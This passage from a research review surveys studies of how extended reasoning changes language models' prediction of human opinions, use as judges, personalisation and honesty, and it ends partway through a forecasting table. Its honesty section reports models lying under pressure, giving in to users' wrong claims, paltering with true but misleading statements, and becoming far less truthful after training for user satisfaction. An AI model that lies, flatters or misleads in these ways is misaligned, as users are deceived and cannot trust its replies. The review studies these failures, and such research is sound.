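The model that predicts 45% gets the label wrong, but its prediction is much closer to the group's actual split than that of the model that predicts 100%. A test of labels would therefore rank them in the opposite order from a test of spreads.

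Good calibration does not prevent this mistake. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, point out that when annotators disagree about an item, a model that is 100% confident in the majority label has no calibration error on it, because the label is right. Estimating how often labels are right is a different ability from estimating how much people disagree, so the better calibration that Yoon and colleagues found in reasoning models does not necessarily help them predict disagreement.

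### Judging which answer is better

Developers often use one language model to grade others' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges with reasoning off and on. It used RewardBench, a set of paired answers with the better one labeled, and presented each pair in both orders.

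| Category | 0.6 billion parameters, off → on | 1.7 billion, off → on | 4 billion, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |
| Average | 51.9% → 62.0% | 67.6% → 77.9% | 79.1% → 89.7% |

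Reasoning raised the average score by about ten points at every model size. But many RewardBench items test whether a model can find an error rather than whether it knows what people like. Almost half of the benchmark's pairs (1,431 of 2,985) are in the Reasoning category, which compares correct mathematics or code with a faulty version. Some Chat Hard pairs also have a checkable answer. Jayarao and colleagues used only verifiable pairs to test whether padding a wrong answer would mislead the judge, and their results cover only Chat Hard and Reasoning. Those two categories account for nine tenths of the largest model's gain.

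The smaller models also improved on ordinary chat, by 19 and 7 points, so the benefit extends beyond mathematics and code. This benefit almost disappeared on safety, where written grading criteria helped the largest model more than reasoning did (95.3% with criteria, 87.7% with reasoning). Whether a refusal is right depends on a policy, and a model cannot work out the details of that policy without being given them.

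Reasoning also made the largest judge more consistent. When the researchers padded the wrong answer, its consistency rose from 73.9% without reasoning to 83.5% with it. All these scores depend on the assumption that each pair has one better answer, so they don't measure whether a judge notices when people would disagree.

### How a group's opinions divide

To test that, Ni and colleagues used items that several human annotators had labelled. Some labels marked hate speech or emotion in online posts, and others marked the more helpful chatbot answer. Models read the annotators' guidelines and estimated what share of people would apply a label.

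The researchers compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary models built from the same base, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Developers had trained the ordinary models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. The researchers ran the ordinary models both with and without a chain-of-thought prompt.

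On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in 62% of 50 comparisons. On contested items, where between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority, they came closer in only 18%. The table shows how far the average estimate was from the true share on contested items when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Contested items | Ordinary model, direct | Ordinary model, CoT | Reasoning model |
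|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 27.2 points | 20.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Hate speech | 23.3 points | 20.7 points | 22.2 points |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 points | 23.7 points | 26.0 points |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 points | 21.7 points | 26.1 points |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 points | 19.3 points | 24.6 points |

The reasoning models were less accurate than ordinary models with a CoT prompt on all five sets, but more accurate than direct answers on four. When the prompt included solved examples, they were also less accurate than direct answers on four of the five. RLVR-style reasoning was therefore clearly worse than a short chain of thought, but its results against no reasoning were mixed.

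Selecting contested items favours cautious estimates. The true share always lies between a third and two thirds, so a model that answered "50%" every time would never be wrong by more than 16.7 points, which is less than every average error in the table. A possible explanation for both results is that reasoning training makes estimates more extreme, which reduces error when most people agree and increases it when they do not.

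The reasoning traces suggest how this could happen. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model concentrated on the labelling guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. Training on checkable problems may encourage this assumption, because in mathematics everyone who follows the rules reaches the same answer.

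Trace length seems to matter less. When the researchers extended the traces with "Wait", estimates on contested items improved in 60% of comparisons after one extension and 57.5% after two, and neither result differed significantly from chance. Forcing more reasoning neither reduced nor worsened the loss, which suggests that the training is the main cause.

A broader test also found a flat return. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 sets of survey questions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks with data on how people had answered. If $P$ is the true spread of answers, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ an equal split between the options, the basic score is

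$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right),$$

where TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between two spreads. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an equal split scores 0. For the offensive remark, a prediction of 100% has a distance of 0.4 and an equal split has a distance of 0.1, which gives a score of −300. (To avoid such extreme values on nearly even questions, the researchers divide by the average distance for the whole dataset.)

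| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 (off) | 39.5 (4,000 tokens) |
| o4-mini | 27.8 (low) | 29.0 (high) |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 (direct) | 33.1 (CoT) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9 (direct) | 33.2 (CoT) |

These models all had plenty of room to improve. Hu, Baumann and colleagues suspect that chain-of-thought reasoning is too rational to match the rules of thumb people use, but they did not test this. All four models date from early 2025.

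Like reasoning training, training a model to follow instructions can narrow its predictions. The same study compared 13 base models, which had learned only to predict text, with versions that had this extra training. The training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and disappeared at a level equal to about a 76–24 split on a two-option question. When people disagreed more than that, the base models predicted better. Training a model to give the single best response may therefore make it worse at representing the range of responses people give.

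### Expecting people to be rational

Suppose someone can take $40 or flip a coin for a chance at $100. The flip is worth $50 on average, so someone maximising expected value would choose it, but many people prefer the certain $40. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2024), models predicted people's choices on 9,831 problems of this kind.

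With a CoT prompt, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that maximised expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. The model had greatly overestimated how closely people follow the calculation, but its predictions still improved in one respect:

| Model | Correlation with people's choices, direct → CoT | Squared error, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|
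| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.128 → 0.197 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.114 → 0.163 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.137 → 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.199 → 0.164 |

Reasoning made all four models better at predicting which gambles would be more popular, but it increased three models' errors in predicting how popular each gamble would be. If 60% of people choose a gamble, predicting that everyone will choose it gives a squared error of 0.16, while predicting an even split gives 0.01.

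Part of the rise in error comes from the experiment's design. With CoT, the models gave the same answer every time in trial runs, so the researchers ran each problem only once, which limited the prediction to 0% or 100%. For direct answers from the two Llama models and GPT-4 Turbo, they averaged at least 15 runs, so the prediction could fall in between. They ran GPT-4o once per problem in both conditions, and its error fell with CoT. The models also tended to predict rational choices when the researchers asked for the percentage directly, so the design doesn't fully explain that tendency.

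When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys rather than people, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had actually chosen. The model could therefore predict less rational choices, but did not do so by default when asked about people.

People make a similar mistake about one another. In another experiment, participants inferred what someone liked from what that person had chosen, mostly as if the choice had been rational. The inferences GPT-4o made with CoT had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' inferences. A model's account of other people can therefore sound convincing to users even when it predicts behaviour poorly.

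Later work suggests that as models get better at reasoning, their judgements first move closer to people's and can then move away from them. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented variations on noughts and crosses and asked more than 450 people how fair or how much fun they would be, before anyone had played them. Reasoning models generally predicted the fairness judgements better than ordinary models did. Among OpenAI's models, the match with people's judgements improved up to o3 but was worse for GPT-5.

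GPT-5's estimates of fairness were too accurate to resemble those of beginners. They explained 82% of the variation in the results of perfect play (measured by $R^2$), compared with 71% for o3's estimates and 62% for people's. Collins and colleagues also found it harder to make GPT-5 imitate a beginner than to make o3 play closer to the optimum. On fun, reasoning models again generally did better than ordinary ones, but more advanced models were not consistently closer to people. These comparisons are between different models, so they do not show how more reasoning would affect any one model.

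Other replies concern models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models with thinking enabled were consistently more rational in tests of judgement and choice, while ordinary models often barely responded to differences in expected value. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like responses on tasks about preferences but often gave rational ones on tasks about beliefs, so greater ability does not make every response more rational. Neither result shows how well a model predicts other people's choices, since a model could choose rationally and still predict that other people won't.

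### One person's taste

Predicting what one person wants requires evidence about that person, and a model that lacks it may invent plausible reasons. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) studied this by predicting whether people would buy a product. The predictions were best when they used reasons taken from people's own explanations. Reasons simulated by a language model often made predictions worse, commonly because they repeated the product concept. One real respondent doubted that plant-based ingredients could give adequate protection, an objection that a model repeating the concept would miss.

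People's explanations can mislead too, as they did when Wilson and Schooler asked students to analyse their taste in jam, but they still contain information about the person. The argument about missing information implies that reasons made up by a model add no information beyond what is already in the prompt and the model's weights.

Reasoning can help when the prompt contains evidence of what the user prefers. In *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), models read long chat histories in which users revealed their tastes indirectly. For example, an email that a user wanted help with might show what they like to eat. The model then chose which of four reasonable replies best suited that user. OpenAI's models scored only 37–48% overall, compared with 25% for guessing, and the reasoning models GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were among the top scorers.

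Jiang and colleagues conclude that reasoning, rather than the ability to handle long texts, determines success. Cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations brought no significant gain, which suggests that length was not the main difficulty. But they did not test any model with reasoning both on and off, so the top models may have scored higher for other reasons.

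The models' errors show that they relied heavily on stereotypes. Average accuracy was 48.9% when a user's taste fitted the stereotype for their background and 33.0% when it contradicted the stereotype. The models scored 17.5%, below chance, when they had to distinguish the user's own tastes from someone else's.

After reinforcement learning with reasoning enabled, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 53.8% on the multiple-choice questions, overtaking the larger models, including GPT-5-Chat at 45.6%. A model can therefore learn from rewards to infer preferences when each question has a marked answer. However, GPT-5 generated the users and their conversations, and each simulated user had a definite preference, whereas real people's tastes may be less consistent.

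*MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison, on a different task. Two Qwen3 models wrote abstracts, product reviews and posts in the manner of particular users, with thinking off and on. The researchers measured how closely the results resembled what each user had really written:

| Measure of similarity | 1.7 billion parameters, off → on | 4 billion, off → on |
|---|---|---|
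| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.266 → 0.291 | 0.333 → 0.322 |
| METEOR (matched words, allowing for variants) | 0.144 → 0.162 | 0.199 → 0.185 |
| BERTScore (similar meaning) | 0.838 → 0.835 | 0.847 → 0.834 |

Thinking improved two of the three scores for the smaller model and lowered all three for the larger one, mostly by small amounts. This is compatible with *PersonaMem-v2*, because a model can choose a reply by combining clues from the history and eliminating options, but to sound like a particular person it must reproduce many small habits that are hard to state as rules. Similarity to an existing text is also an imperfect measure of taste, because a user might prefer a review that shares few words with their own. Real users did not say which result they liked better in either study.

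### Writing what people like

OpenAI reported in 2024 that human raters strongly preferred its first reasoning model, o1-preview, to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. These were two different models, and raters in the technical categories could reward correct answers as well as good writing.

A later study, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), focused on fiction. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of short stories, one by a reasoning model and one by an ordinary model, without knowing which model had written which. The researchers also built an automatic judge from several language models, whose scores had correlated at 0.64 with human ratings of older stories.

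| Pairing | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic effort, and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high effort, and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

It is uncertain whether readers preferred GPT-5. One version of the paper gave intervals of 53–70% and 56–73% for the two effort levels, both above chance. Another version analysed the same votes and gave much wider intervals, 43–78% and 46–81%, which include 50%. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is also compatible with no difference, and readers agreed with one another on only 54% of judgements.

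Only the two GPT-5 settings compare different reasoning lengths in the same model. At high effort, GPT-5 used about one and a half times as many reasoning tokens as at automatic effort and won 88 of 140 votes, compared with 84. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more, so it can rule out a dramatic improvement but not a moderate one.

The judge is less wrong than the gap between 98.3% and 55.2% suggests, because the readers' figure counts individual votes, while the judge gives one verdict per pair. If 55% of readers preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that always agreed with the majority would choose that model 100% of the time. Like the model that said everyone would find the remark offensive, that judge would be right about the majority but wrong about how much people disagreed.

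That defence fails for the DeepSeek pairs, where most votes went to the ordinary model but the judge chose the reasoning model in 19 pairs out of 20. Part of the bias may come from style, since the judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length, so something else must have contributed. A developer using this judge to choose between the DeepSeek models would have picked the one whose stories readers, if anything, liked less.

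## Honesty under deliberation

Reasoning can help a model identify an answer as false or misleading, but it can also produce reasons for giving that answer anyway. In studies from 2025 and 2026, reasoning mostly made models more likely to recommend honesty and less likely to accept a user's mistake. However, it did not reliably stop them from lying under pressure, and in one study it made misleading replies more common.

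### Lies, sycophancy and misleading truths

Honesty means saying what one believes, whether or not it is correct. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends a listener to accept. It treats a language model's "belief" as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favours a different one. A hallucination is therefore not a lie unless the model gives the correct answer when asked neutrally.

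Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers usually measure it by adding a wrong suggestion to a question and checking whether the answer changes. Paltering is using literally true statements to create a false impression.

Suppose an assistant sells investment funds. Its file shows that one fund has returned 9% a year for ten years and is high-risk. A customer writes, "I think this fund is low-risk. Is it?"

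| Reply | False | Lie | Sycophantic | Paltering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's low-risk", though customers who give no opinion hear the truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Yes, it's low-risk", which every customer hears | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "It has returned 9% a year for ten years", with nothing about risk | No | No | No | Yes |
| "No, it's high-risk", from a file that is out of date | Yes | No | No | No |

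A model can also be sycophantic without lying, if the customer's remark changes what the model believes. A test of one kind of honesty may therefore miss the others.

### Moral choices in which honesty has a price

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on everyday dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. The model chooses between correcting the manager and saying nothing, and the prompt adds that telling the truth means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The study covered Gemini 3 Flash and six open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. The open-weight models either chose at once or reasoned first, in some runs for exactly 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

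Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as honesty required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning made the honest option more likely in every model family, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Yuan and colleagues chart the gains for each model but give no overall figure. The average gain could be at most about 20 points, because the models already favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash became more honest with reasoning, but the result was almost the same at its low, medium and high settings.

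Some of the gain in honesty came from the instruction to deliberate. When asked to answer after that instruction but before writing any reasoning, the model had often already switched to the honest option. The models also tended to favour the last option, and reasoning weakened this tendency. The gain was larger when the deceptive option came last, but it mostly appeared in the other order too.

People seem to respond the opposite way. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments by Valerio Capraro and others in which people playing deception games were more honest under time pressure. But those players were deciding whether to deceive someone, while the models only recommended a choice. As with the questionnaire about being switched off, the recommendation does not show what a model would do.

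The dilemmas also cover more than lying. One involves accepting praise in silence, which is not a lie by Ren and colleagues' definition. In another, a pregnant woman is deciding whether to tell her conservative community, and advising her to keep her pregnancy private is not obviously dishonest. A shift towards the option labelled "honest" is therefore not always an improvement.

### What the traces reveal about the choice

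If a model chose honesty because it had built a case for it, a reader should be able to predict the choice from the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash reasoning traces from the largest Gemma model, cut off just before the decision, and had it guess the outcome. Half the traces led to honesty and half to deception. Gemini guessed correctly for about 97% of the traces that led to honesty and 53% of those that led to deception, which the researchers describe as no better than chance.

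The traces are more informative than that suggests, because Gemini rarely guessed "deception". It did so for about 53% of the deceptive traces but only 3% of the honest ones. When it predicted deception, it was therefore right in about

$$\frac{53}{53+3} \approx 95\%$$

of cases. When it predicted honesty, it was right in only 97 of every 144 cases, or 67%. A trace that leans towards deception is a reliable warning, but almost half of the deceptive choices came without one.

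Cutting the traces also removed some of the evidence. In one dilemma, a babysitter has given chicken to the child of strict vegetarians and must either say that the child ate it or falsely claim to have eaten it. The model weighed both options in the part of the trace that was kept, but explained why it preferred the lie only in the part that was removed.

Reasoning also changed different models' answers on different dilemmas. Among the dilemmas where reasoning switched at least one of two models from deception to honesty, it switched both in only about 17%. This counts against the idea that some dilemmas contain a good argument for honesty that any model will reach with enough reasoning.

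### Are deceptive answers less stable?

Yuan and colleagues propose that honest answers occupy larger and more stable regions of a model's internal representations than deceptive ones. They suggest that reasoning moves the model through these representations, which dislodges deceptive answers more easily than honest ones. To test this, they reworded the dilemmas, sampled several traces for each, and added random noise to the model's activations while it reasoned. In each test, deceptive recommendations flipped more often than honest ones.

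Much of this asymmetry would appear whenever most answers are honest. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 first answers are honest and 200 are deceptive. Sampling again does not change the expected 80% share, so as many answers should move in one direction as in the other. If 40 honest answers become deceptive, about 40 deceptive ones become honest, which is 5% of the first group and 20% of the second. If $p$ is the share of honest answers, and $f_H$ and $f_D$ are the flip rates for honest and deceptive ones,

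$$p\,f_H = (1-p)\,f_D.$$

When 80% of answers are honest, deceptive answers flip four times as often as honest ones, whatever the shape of the internal representations. The flips in each direction cancel out, so they can't explain why reasoning raises the overall honesty rate. The same is roughly true of the rewordings. Noise could change the overall rate, but if it only made choices more random, it would produce a similar asymmetry.

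Two other tests are more informative. In the first, the researchers made a model answer after every sentence of its reasoning. They used equal numbers of traces that switched from honest to deceptive answers and from deceptive to honest ones. The model kept giving honest answers for more sentences in a row than deceptive ones, even in traces that ended in deception.

In the second, they took two traces that had led to the same choice and gradually blended the model's internal state at the end of one into its state at the end of the other. For Gemma 3 12B, the choice stayed honest on every path between two honest traces, and stayed deceptive on 84% of paths between two deceptive ones. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 100% and 50%. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models, neither choice changed on any path until the researchers added noise. The explanation therefore has some support,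 but the evidence varies considerably between models.

### Lying under pressure

The MASK benchmark tests what models assert rather than what they recommend. Each of its 1,500 examples gives the model a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as making a press statement more favourable. Separate neutral questions establish what the model takes to be true. A judge model extracts the position from each reply, and a program checks whether the two positions conflict. The results matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample.

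By this measure, a model that evades the question or misleads by leaving something out is not lying, so the fund seller that mentions only past returns would not count as lying. Nor can a model lie if it has no consistent belief. If reasoning makes a model's neutral answers more consistent, more of its false statements may count as lies, which could hide an improvement in honesty.

Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Reasoning models did not consistently lie less than other models. DeepSeek-R1 lied less often than DeepSeek-V3 (42.9% of cases versus 53.5%), but o3-mini lied more often than GPT-4o (48.6% versus 44.5%).

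Better evidence comes from xAI, which published MASK results for its Grok models with reasoning on and off. The table combines results from the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

| Share of questions on which the model lied | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 63% | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with an instruction to be truthful | 54% | 21% |
| Grok 4.1 | 46% | 49% |

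These tests used MASK's 1,000 public questions, enough that the 16-point drop in Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate is too large to be chance, though the three-point rise in Grok 4.1's could be. Reasoning therefore made Grok 4 Fast more honest and made no clear difference to Grok 4.1.

Telling Grok 4 Fast to be truthful reduced its lies by 26 points with reasoning and by only 9 without it. Reasoning may have helped mainly by getting the model to follow the instruction. If so, it could also help a model follow an instruction to mislead. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests that better instruction-following may have made Grok 4.20 more honest than Grok 4, but also links better instruction-following to greater compliance with system prompts that encourage misuse.

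### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, asked six older models about 6,000 questions. About half had a correct answer, and the rest asked for opinions or moral judgements. The researchers then repeated each question, with either the user or "a Stanford professor" suggesting a different answer. The table shows how often models that first answered correctly then adopted the wrong suggestion.

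| Model | User's suggestion, direct → CoT | Professor's suggestion, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% → 14.5% | 50.4% → 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% → 23.9% | 77.3% → 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% |

Chain-of-thought reasoning made five of the six models less sycophantic, but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more so. The comparison for o3-mini is less clear, because that model reasons internally even when the prompt asks for a direct answer.

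About two fifths of the questions with a correct answer are mathematical. Written steps let a model work out those answers for itself, so reasoning may reduce sycophancy partly by improving calculation rather than by making the model more resistant to the user. Better calculation can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning also generally reduced sycophancy on questions with no correct answer, where sycophancy was much more common.

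Models sometimes resisted the suggestion when answering directly but adopted it after reasoning. The traces in these cases often contained contradictions, calculation errors or invented facts that supported the suggestion. On questions of opinion, they tended to leave out one side. Traces written after a suggestion were otherwise similar to ordinary ones in length, vocabulary and sentence structure, so a reader would have to check the argument to notice the problem.

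Newer models that always reason still often give in to a user's wrong claims. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 462 questions about images, including pathology slides, clocks and mathematical diagrams. They kept the questions each model had answered correctly, then added a wrong claim from the user. On average, Gemini 3 Flash adopted the claim in 17% of cases, Grok 4.2 in 37%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40%, GPT-5.4 mini in 43% and Mistral Small 4 in 60%.

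Some of this deference may be reasonable. Without any pressure, the models got only 46% to 67% of the questions right, so a confident user might well know better on a hard image. The user in this test is always wrong, so a model can't earn credit for accepting a good correction.

A plain assertion was the most effective form of pressure, ahead of a claim of authority. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, however, the professor was usually more persuasive than the user. The wording may explain the difference, since their user only said what the answer "might be".

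Islam and colleagues found no consistent link between the length of a model's reasoning and its sycophancy. The correlations were weak, and their direction varied between models. But the lengths varied naturally and each model ran at a single setting, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a user raised the reasoning effort.

The content of the reasoning mattered more. For three of the models, the researchers took cases in which the model had given in to every kind of pressure. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before seeing the user's claim, left the claim in the prompt, and let it answer again. This restored 79.2% of the correct answers on mathematical diagrams but only 31.4% on pathology images. The restored reasoning may have stated the correct answer outright, which would make the mathematical result less surprising. The pathology result shows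 that when the answer depends on how a model reads an image, the model often gives in to a user's claim even when it has its own correct reasoning to work from.

xAI's tests also show slightly less sycophancy with reasoning. The rate fell from 13% to 10% for Grok 4 Fast and from 23% to 19% for Grok 4.1. However, such figures depend heavily on the measure. On one test, Grok 4.20 changed its answer in only 4% of cases after a misleading suggestion. On another, its replies differed substantially in 35% of pairs of conversations in which users held opposite beliefs, for example about whether aliens exist.

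### True statements that mislead

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that reasoning can make replies less honest, in *Machine Bullshit*. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, they use "bullshit" to mean speech made without regard for the truth. They wrote 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant gives advice or recommends a product, sometimes with information the user lacks. They ran models, mostly from 2024, with and without a CoT prompt, and had o3-mini label the replies.

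CoT consistently increased paltering and empty rhetoric (fluent language with no substance). For GPT-4o mini, paltering rose by 11.5 points and empty rhetoric by 20.9. Most models used fewer vague qualifiers such as "some studies suggest", so their replies became firmer as well as more misleading. Unsupported claims rose by 16.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

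The increase in paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, is more worrying because in a simulated shop it was among the behaviours that most worsened buyers' decisions, while empty rhetoric had no measurable effect. A model that works out how to present a product well may choose the favourable facts and leave out the rest.

The size of the increase is uncertain because people barely agree on what counts as paltering or empty rhetoric. Agreement among human raters was between 0.03 and 0.18 across the categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of raters agreed. If CoT also made the replies longer, they would have had more room for both faults.

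Training changed honesty far more than the prompt did. Liang and colleagues compared a Llama model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded user satisfaction. When the model had no information about whether a product had the feature a buyer wanted, it claimed the feature was present in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's estimated beliefs changed much less than its claims, so the training mainly made it less honest rather than less informed.

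### Which forms of honesty improve

Reasoning most clearly helps a model keep a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one, especially if the model can work out the answer. It also makes models more likely to recommend honesty in a dilemma. Most of this evidence compares some reasoning with none, and the one model tested at several effort levels, Gemini 3 Flash, gained almost nothing from higher effort. The evidence on lying under pressure is mixed, and the only experiment on paltering (misleading someone with true statements) found that reasoning made it worse.

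The newest results do not show whether reasoning effort affects lying. xAI reports that Grok 4.20, tested at a single effort setting, lied on 27% of questions in a modified version of MASK. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from SpaceXAI (xAI's new name) reports a rate of 1.9% at high effort and gives no result at lower effort. The two models' rates are not comparable because the grading no longer counts obvious role-play as lying.

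Paltering has been tested even less. To measure it without relying on disputed labels, researchers could give a model private facts about a product, vary only its reasoning effort, and then ask buyers what they believe about the product. If buyers held more false beliefs when the model used more effort, its replies would be more misleading, even if every sentence in them was true.

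## Forecasting which abilities will improve

Because extended reasoning helps calculation far more than it helps a model guess what people like, it is tempting to forecast that future models will improve unevenly too. The argument runs:

1. Extended reasoning helps most on tasks whose steps a model can compute and check.
2. It adds little to some other abilities people value, such as predicting how opinions divide.
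3. Progress that comes from better reasoning will therefore raise calculation and similar abilities faster than the others.

The conclusion covers only progress from reasoning. Models also improve through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At OpenAI, pretraining contributed little between 2023 and late 2025 but a great deal in 2026. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which source of progress dominates next.

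### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that reasoning helps most with calculation. Sprague and colleagues saw this pattern in the prompted models they surveyed, and in late 2026 reasoning improved Gemini 4 Carbon's results far more on mathematics than on vision.

However, not all checkable tasks benefit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* looked for a change in the rate of progress around the arrival of reasoning models. Progress sped up on other measures but followed a single straight line on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. A program can check that code, so if checkability were enough, progress should have sped up there too. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such a restricted setting. If so, improvement also depends on what developers choose to train for.

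A little reasoning can improve both factual recall and calibration, so the list of abilities that gain little from extended reasoning is shorter than it first appears. The lack of improvement is more consistent for inferring desires and intentions and for predicting how a group divides, but this evidence comes mainly from models released in 2025 or earlier.

The last step depends on the assumption that reasoning drives progress, which was probably true for a time. According to Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Progress Has Sped Up*, the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. Growth in that length sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both dates roughly match the rise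 of reasoning models. But Epoch warns that several things changed within a few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the timing doesn't establish how much the written reasoning contributed.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to coding agents that help with AI development. nostalgebraist asks whether it simply came from Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI. If so, each company gets this acceleration once, and a forecaster should not expect the pace to double again for the same reason.

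None of this directly shows that progress was uneven, because an index merges many abilities into one number. The index could start rising twice as fast whether social inference did not improve at all or every ability improved together.

### Flat with effort, rising across models

An ability can gain little from extra reasoning within each model and still improve from one model to the next. Factual recall is an example. On AA-Omniscience, raising reasoning effort above low improved the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 only slightly, but at the same high setting GPT-5.5 scored 15 points more than GPT-5, perhaps partly because it attempted more questions. Someone who extrapolated only from the gains between effort settings would have forecast almost no progress between the two models.

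Training rewards can also change whether an ability improves. After reinforcement learning, a small Qwen3 model chose replies that suited a user's taste better than much larger models did, and newer training has made some models more likely to decline questions they cannot answer. Such rewards require something to compare the model's output with, which could be a single correct answer or the recorded split in a group's opinions. Predictions of that split could be scored with the same proper scoring rules that work for confidence.

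Models can therefore be trained to predict how opinions divide wherever someone has recorded enough opinions. Training them to predict what a particular manager meant by a nod is harder, because often nobody has recorded the answer. How quickly an ability improves may depend more on which data exist than on whether the task resembles mathematics.

Search and other tools can supply facts that no amount of reasoning would produce. In the climate study by Lacombe and colleagues, web search helped far more than a larger reasoning budget. Search is less useful when nobody has published the answer, as is usually true of one person's tastes or private intentions.

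### A worked forecast with two slopes

An invented example shows how these objections affect a forecast. Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 today on a test of calculation and 40 on a test of predicting opinions. Let $G$ be the number of model generations from now and $E$ the number of times the model's reasoning doubles in length. The scores are

$$\text{calculation} = 40 + 5G + 10E,$$

$$\text{opinions} = 40 + 8G + E.$$

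Each doubling of the amount of reasoning raises calculation scores by ten points and opinion scores by one, which is consistent with the argument that progress will be uneven. Each new model generation raises opinion scores slightly more than a doubling of reasoning does.

| What happens next | Generations | Doublings | Calculation | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
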